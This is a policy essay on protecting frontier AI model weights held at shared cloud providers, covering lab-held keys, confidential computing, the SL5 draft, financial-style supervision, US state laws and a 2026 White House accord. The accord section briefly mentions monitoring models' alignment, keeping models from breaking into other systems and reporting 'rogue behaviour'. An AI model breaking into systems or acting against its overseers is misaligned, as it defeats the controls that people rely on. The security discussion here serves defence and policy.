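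No lab seems to have published what such a system costs. A lab running one needs staff on call at all hours, a quick way to revoke access when people leave, and a procedure for restoring access when someone loses a security device. That procedure is easy to get wrong. If an engineer can regain access by replying to a company email, so can anyone who controls the email system. The lab also loses some of the benefit of the provider's ability to spot attacks across thousands of customers. Using the system only for the weights limits these drawbacks, because most employees never need to use it.

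A lab that replaces a shared identity provider with its own system creates another target, which it may defend less well than Microsoft or Google would. The SolarWinds victims ran their own sign-in servers, but each secret the attackers stole worked for only one victim. Such a lab may face a higher risk of theft, but it is less likely to lose its weights on the same day as its rivals.

A lab is safer if getting its weights requires both the provider's approval to fetch the files and the lab's approval to decrypt them. Suppose an intruder has a 1% yearly chance of breaking into the provider and a 3% chance of breaking into the lab's identity system. If either break-in were enough to get the weights, the lab's yearly risk would be about 4%. If the intruder needs both, the risk falls to 0.03%, assuming the two break-ins are independent. A capable state would probably attempt both, so the true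 figure would be higher.

### Fewer copies and dedicated buildings

In the talk *Security*, a leader of the group behind the SL5 draft said that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. These copies are easy for a lab to give up, because removing them causes some inconvenience but takes away very little computing capacity.

Reducing the number of serving sites is more expensive. Suppose each site has a 0.2% yearly chance of a theft by someone with physical access. A lab with 20 sites then has a 3.9% chance of at least one such theft, and a lab with five has a 1% chance. But the lab with five sites loses a fifth of its capacity when one fails, rather than a twentieth. Chips are also scarce, so labs rent them wherever they can. Cutting sites helps much less against an intruder in the provider's central systems, who needs to reach only one copy.

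A compromise is to choose which models run at each site based on the risk. In a statement on its projects abroad, OpenAI says it will assess the risk before each deployment, since some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain environments. It also says that nobody will have access to its models without its direct approval. A lab could do the same at home, serving smaller models from many rented sites while keeping its most capable one at a few sites it guards itself.

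The SL5 draft describes a very strict version of such a place. Each area that holds weights must be in a single building and have no connection to the internet. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, wireless devices are banned, and only signed software can run. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave, so the limit still works even if an intruder controls every computer inside. The draft doesn't set a figure for this limit, but at about 0.5 megabits per second, a 2-terabyte model would take a year to copy. That rate still allows roughly 10,000 English words a second, which is plenty for researchers but not enough for a popular chatbot.

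The rules conflict with how labs work now. Anthropic's main training cluster spans several American sites, but the draft forbids direct network connections between areas that hold weights. Labs would have to move large amounts of data between these areas on encrypted drives, which might make training across distant sites impossible. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

The draft network also has no publicly accessible parts. It is meant for training and internal use, on the expectation that more of the best models' value will come from doing research inside the lab. This is plausible for a model that can automate AI research. But if the lab also sells access to that model from ordinary data centres, a thief can steal the copy there instead of breaking into the fortified building.

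### Which measures for which attackers

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a lab could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professional but opportunistic attackers. Level 3 adds cybercrime groups and insiders. Level 4 covers ordinary operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable agencies. Thiergart and colleagues compare a level 5 operation to one in which 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art work for years with up to $1 billion.

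A lab-held key and a separate approval system probably give the most protection for the money against an intrusion that relies on forged tokens, whatever the attacker's level. They need no new hardware and could prevent the theft of stored copies of models from several labs at once. Confidential computing becomes important when the attacker may control the hypervisor. Dedicated buildings are worth the expense mainly for models that a state would make a top-priority target.

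According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at security levels 4 and 5. RAND's conditions are that the enclave must resist physical attack, create and keep the key to the model weights itself, and run software that has been audited and signed in advance. Intel and AMD say that physical attacks are outside their products' scope, and the SL5 draft says the same of commercial AI chips. A lab using this equipment therefore can't rely on the chips alone to resist physical attack.

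RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years, SecurityWeek reported. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach security level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard lists OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief as contributors, with a disclaimer that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The draft concentrates on buildings and chips because they take years to plan. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable AI chips will exist in time and whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

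The table rates each measure against the four ways into a provider described in the previous section. The ratings assume that the lab sets up each measure properly.

| Measure | Forged identity | Control plane | Escape from a customer's machine | Staff with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing, with the key service outside the provider | Strong, if the key service rejects the forged identity | Strong | Strong by design, but software attacks broke it on some AMD chips in 2026 | Weak on current server chips |
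| Lab-held keys alone | Protect stored copies | Protect stored copies | No help for a running model | Protect disks but not memory |
| Separate identity system guarding the key | Strong for stored copies | Protects stored copies | Little | Little |
| Fewer serving sites | Little | Little | Some, with fewer servers to attack | Good |
| Dedicated, isolated building run by the lab | Strong, if it has its own sign-in system | Strong, with no outside provider in control | Strong, with no other customers | Depends on the lab's own guards and staff |
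| Outgoing data limit on the lab's own equipment | Slows copying from serving machines | Slows copying from serving machines | Slows copying | Doesn't stop someone carrying out a drive |

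## Who oversees the shared providers

Nobody seems to be responsible for the risk that several labs have their weights stolen together. A lab that holds its own keys or serves its models from fewer sites protects only itself. Each lab can question its own suppliers, but it doesn't know which models its rivals keep with them or who holds the keys to those models. It also has little reason to find out, since its own chance of a theft is roughly the same whatever its rivals do. A cloud company knows which labs rent from it, so it could work out much of what an intruder in its central systems might reach. But it would suffer only part of the harm if thieves took everything, and it can't see the copies that those labs keep with other providers.

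### How finance supervises its shared suppliers

Like an AI lab, a bank can check its own contract with Amazon, but not how many other banks would stop working if Amazon's cloud failed. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, has monitored banks' reliance on cloud companies since 2018. According to HM Treasury (2024), Britain's finance ministry, the committee concluded in 2021 that relying on these companies could make the financial system less stable unless regulators oversaw them more directly.

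The EU named its critical providers before Britain did. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and markets collected data from these registers, then assessed which suppliers were critical. DORA's criteria are how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how far they rely on it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace.

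On 18 November 2025, EU regulators published a list of 19 companies designated as critical ICT third-party providers under DORA. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the list as a mix of hyperscalers, data centre and network companies, and suppliers of specialist financial technology. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*).

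Each company has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. The overseer can demand documents and inspect premises, and it can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months. It can recommend changes but can't order them. A provider may decline and explain why, but national supervisors can then, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of the service. This threat is fairly weak against a company like Amazon, because a supplier qualifies for the list partly by being hard to replace.

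The British regime came into force on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury had not designated any firms as the first anniversary approached, according to MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year with no firms designated*. In October 2025, a cloud outage affected many financial firms. The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

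HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* reports that the Treasury announced its first four critical third parties on 10 July 2026 and that the designations took effect three days later. The Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as British or European units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee the four companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, though the committee had asked for AI providers too.

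Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares the six fundamental rules for these companies to the principles that British financial firms already follow. These broad rules cover matters such as integrity, sound risk management and openness with regulators. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that the Treasury can designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption of its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. Even then, the supplier answers to the regulators only for the services it provides to financial firms.

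### What the same approach would show about AI labs

The four companies on the British list also host most of the frontier models that labs run on rented machines. A bank and a lab that use Azure depend on the same identity service, so a financial supervisor who found that Microsoft had stopped replacing its signing keys could protect both by getting Microsoft to fix the problem. Such fixes, which require no paperwork from labs, are probably the main benefit labs get from financial supervision.

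Supervisors would learn very little about the weights. The labs are not financial firms, so they file no registers. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock would list Amazon as a supplier, and perhaps Anthropic further down the chain. If hundreds of banks did this, supervisors would see that much of the industry depended on Claude, but not which data centres held its weights or who controlled the keys. CoreWeave and SpaceX, which also rent machines to labs, are on neither list.

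Financial supervisors also worry mainly about services stopping. They tend to ask whether a bank could keep operating if its provider failed, and having a second provider often helps. But keeping a second copy of model weights with another provider can raise the risk of theft. In the earlier illustration, it nearly doubled a lab's chance of a theft. A supervisor of AI labs would have to ask how many labs' weights an intruder could read after taking over a provider's central systems.

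A register that answered this question could be short. For each of its most capable models, a lab would state:

- which companies hold a copy, including any that sublet machines to the lab's own supplier;
- whether each copy is in use or in encrypted storage;
- who runs the service that releases the decryption key;
- which identity provider checks the people and programs that can ask for the key.

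Suppose three labs rent from Amazon. Two keep their encryption keys in Amazon's key service, and the third runs its own key service elsewhere with separate sign-ins. The three look equally exposed in the published contracts. The register would show that an intruder in Amazon's key service might be able to decrypt two labs' stored weights but not the third's. It would also show that all three had readable copies of their weights running on Amazon's machines. The entry on subletting would identify a lab that relied on CoreWeave through Microsoft.

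### What American AI laws require

Three American states have laws that place safety duties on companies that develop frontier models. A cloud company that also trains frontier models, such as Google, may have duties for its own models, but hosting a customer's weights doesn't make it their developer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by internal or external parties. The law makes no exception for weights stored on another company's computers, so the developer's duty should extend to a rented data centre. This wording also avoids the argument over Anthropic's old promise, because it covers a cloud company's employees whether they count as internal or external.

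SB 53 mostly requires labs to describe their security, though. It doesn't set a level of security, and a lab could probably comply by writing that it relies on its providers for physical protection and then doing so. The word "unreleased" is also slightly unclear. It most naturally refers to weights the lab has not published. If it referred to models the lab has not launched, the requirement would exclude the copies that serve customers, which are the most widely spread.

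SB 53's reporting rule would not cover most thefts of model weights from a host. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves took three labs' weights from one provider and nobody had yet been hurt, the rule would not require any of the labs to report it. The provider would have no duty as a host to report it either. If the provider discovered the intrusion first, the labs might find out only if their contracts required it to tell them or it chose to.

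New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have required them to report theft of weights if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That test would have covered many more breaches at a host than California's does, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor who asked where a lab's weights were could learn a lot about that lab's hosts, but each audit would cover only one lab.

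### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, laws might follow.

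According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. That leaves two of the largest hosts of other companies' models outside the accord. Google and SpaceX (through xAI) signed, and each is both a developer and a host.

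The accord asks companies for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended), including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors oversees the results.

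Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes passages from the first three layers. These passages concern what models might do and don't mention theft of weights or cloud hosts. A lab could still include the security of its weights among its controls, which would give an auditor a reason to examine its providers. But a lab could apparently meet the commitment with an audit that didn't check where its weights were stored.

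In October, the administration's AI task force told the labs to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Again, the concern was not with who might steal the models.

The task force met the six signatories on 3 December and set the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes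 the White House as saying the auditors will "monitor model safety", which suggests much the same scope as in September.

The accord also doesn't define who may carry out an audit or what counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and that customers may mistake a narrow audit for approval of the whole system. Desai's company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. An audit of Google, for example, might examine Gemini closely and leave out the systems that hold Claude's weights.

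If one firm audited several labs, including their hosting, it could know more about their shared exposure than any official does. It would normally have to keep each client's information confidential, so it couldn't warn one lab about another's arrangements. Its files would also be worth stealing, much as Mercor's were.

### Should officials see the whole map?

The most serious objection to a central register is that the register itself would be dangerous. A thief could use a complete list of where labs keep their weights, and who holds the keys, to decide which provider to attack first. Governments don't always protect sensitive information well. Storm-0558 read the US Commerce Secretary's email in 2023, and the SolarWinds campaign reached several American agencies. Secrecy has a value here that it doesn't have for a bank's list of software suppliers.

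However, officials could do most of their work with much less than a complete map. They need to know how many labs an intrusion at each provider could expose, and through which shared system, but they don't need addresses, network diagrams or names of staff. A handful of labs could supply this on paper a few times a year, and a few officials with security clearances could keep it off any network. Capable thieves can already work out who rents from whom using filings and job adverts, so the main thing they could learn from the register is who holds the keys. The White House task force would be a plausible home for the register because the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. But labs might reasonably worry that officials would use the information for other purposes.

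Cost is a stronger argument against inspections than against a register. DORA's registers cover thousands of financial firms, while a register for frontier AI would cover only the few companies that train the models. Inspecting a hyperscaler properly takes engineers who understand hypervisors and signing systems, and the hyperscalers want to hire the same people. European and British supervisors are already paying for some of this expertise, or charging the providers for it. A second team of inspectors for AI would repeat much of their work. It might also push every provider towards the same approved design, which would make them more likely to fail at the same time.

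The cloud companies already have strong reasons to protect their customers. A provider that let a lab's weights be stolen could lose much of its business, and outside assessors regularly test the large providers' controls for certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These pressures probably explain why large providers defend themselves better than most companies could. But long contracts make it expensive for a lab to leave after a breach, and a provider has less reason to spend money preventing harm to people who aren't its customers. Microsoft had both the commercial incentives and the certifications in 2023, and Storm-0558 still breached its systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate.

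The case for a small confidential register therefore seems fairly good, and much stronger than the case for a separate inspectorate. A register would also interfere far less with the market than the 50% limit on operating systems that Geer and colleagues proposed in 2003. If officials found that three labs relied on the same key service, they could ask one lab to move its keys while all three kept renting the same machines.
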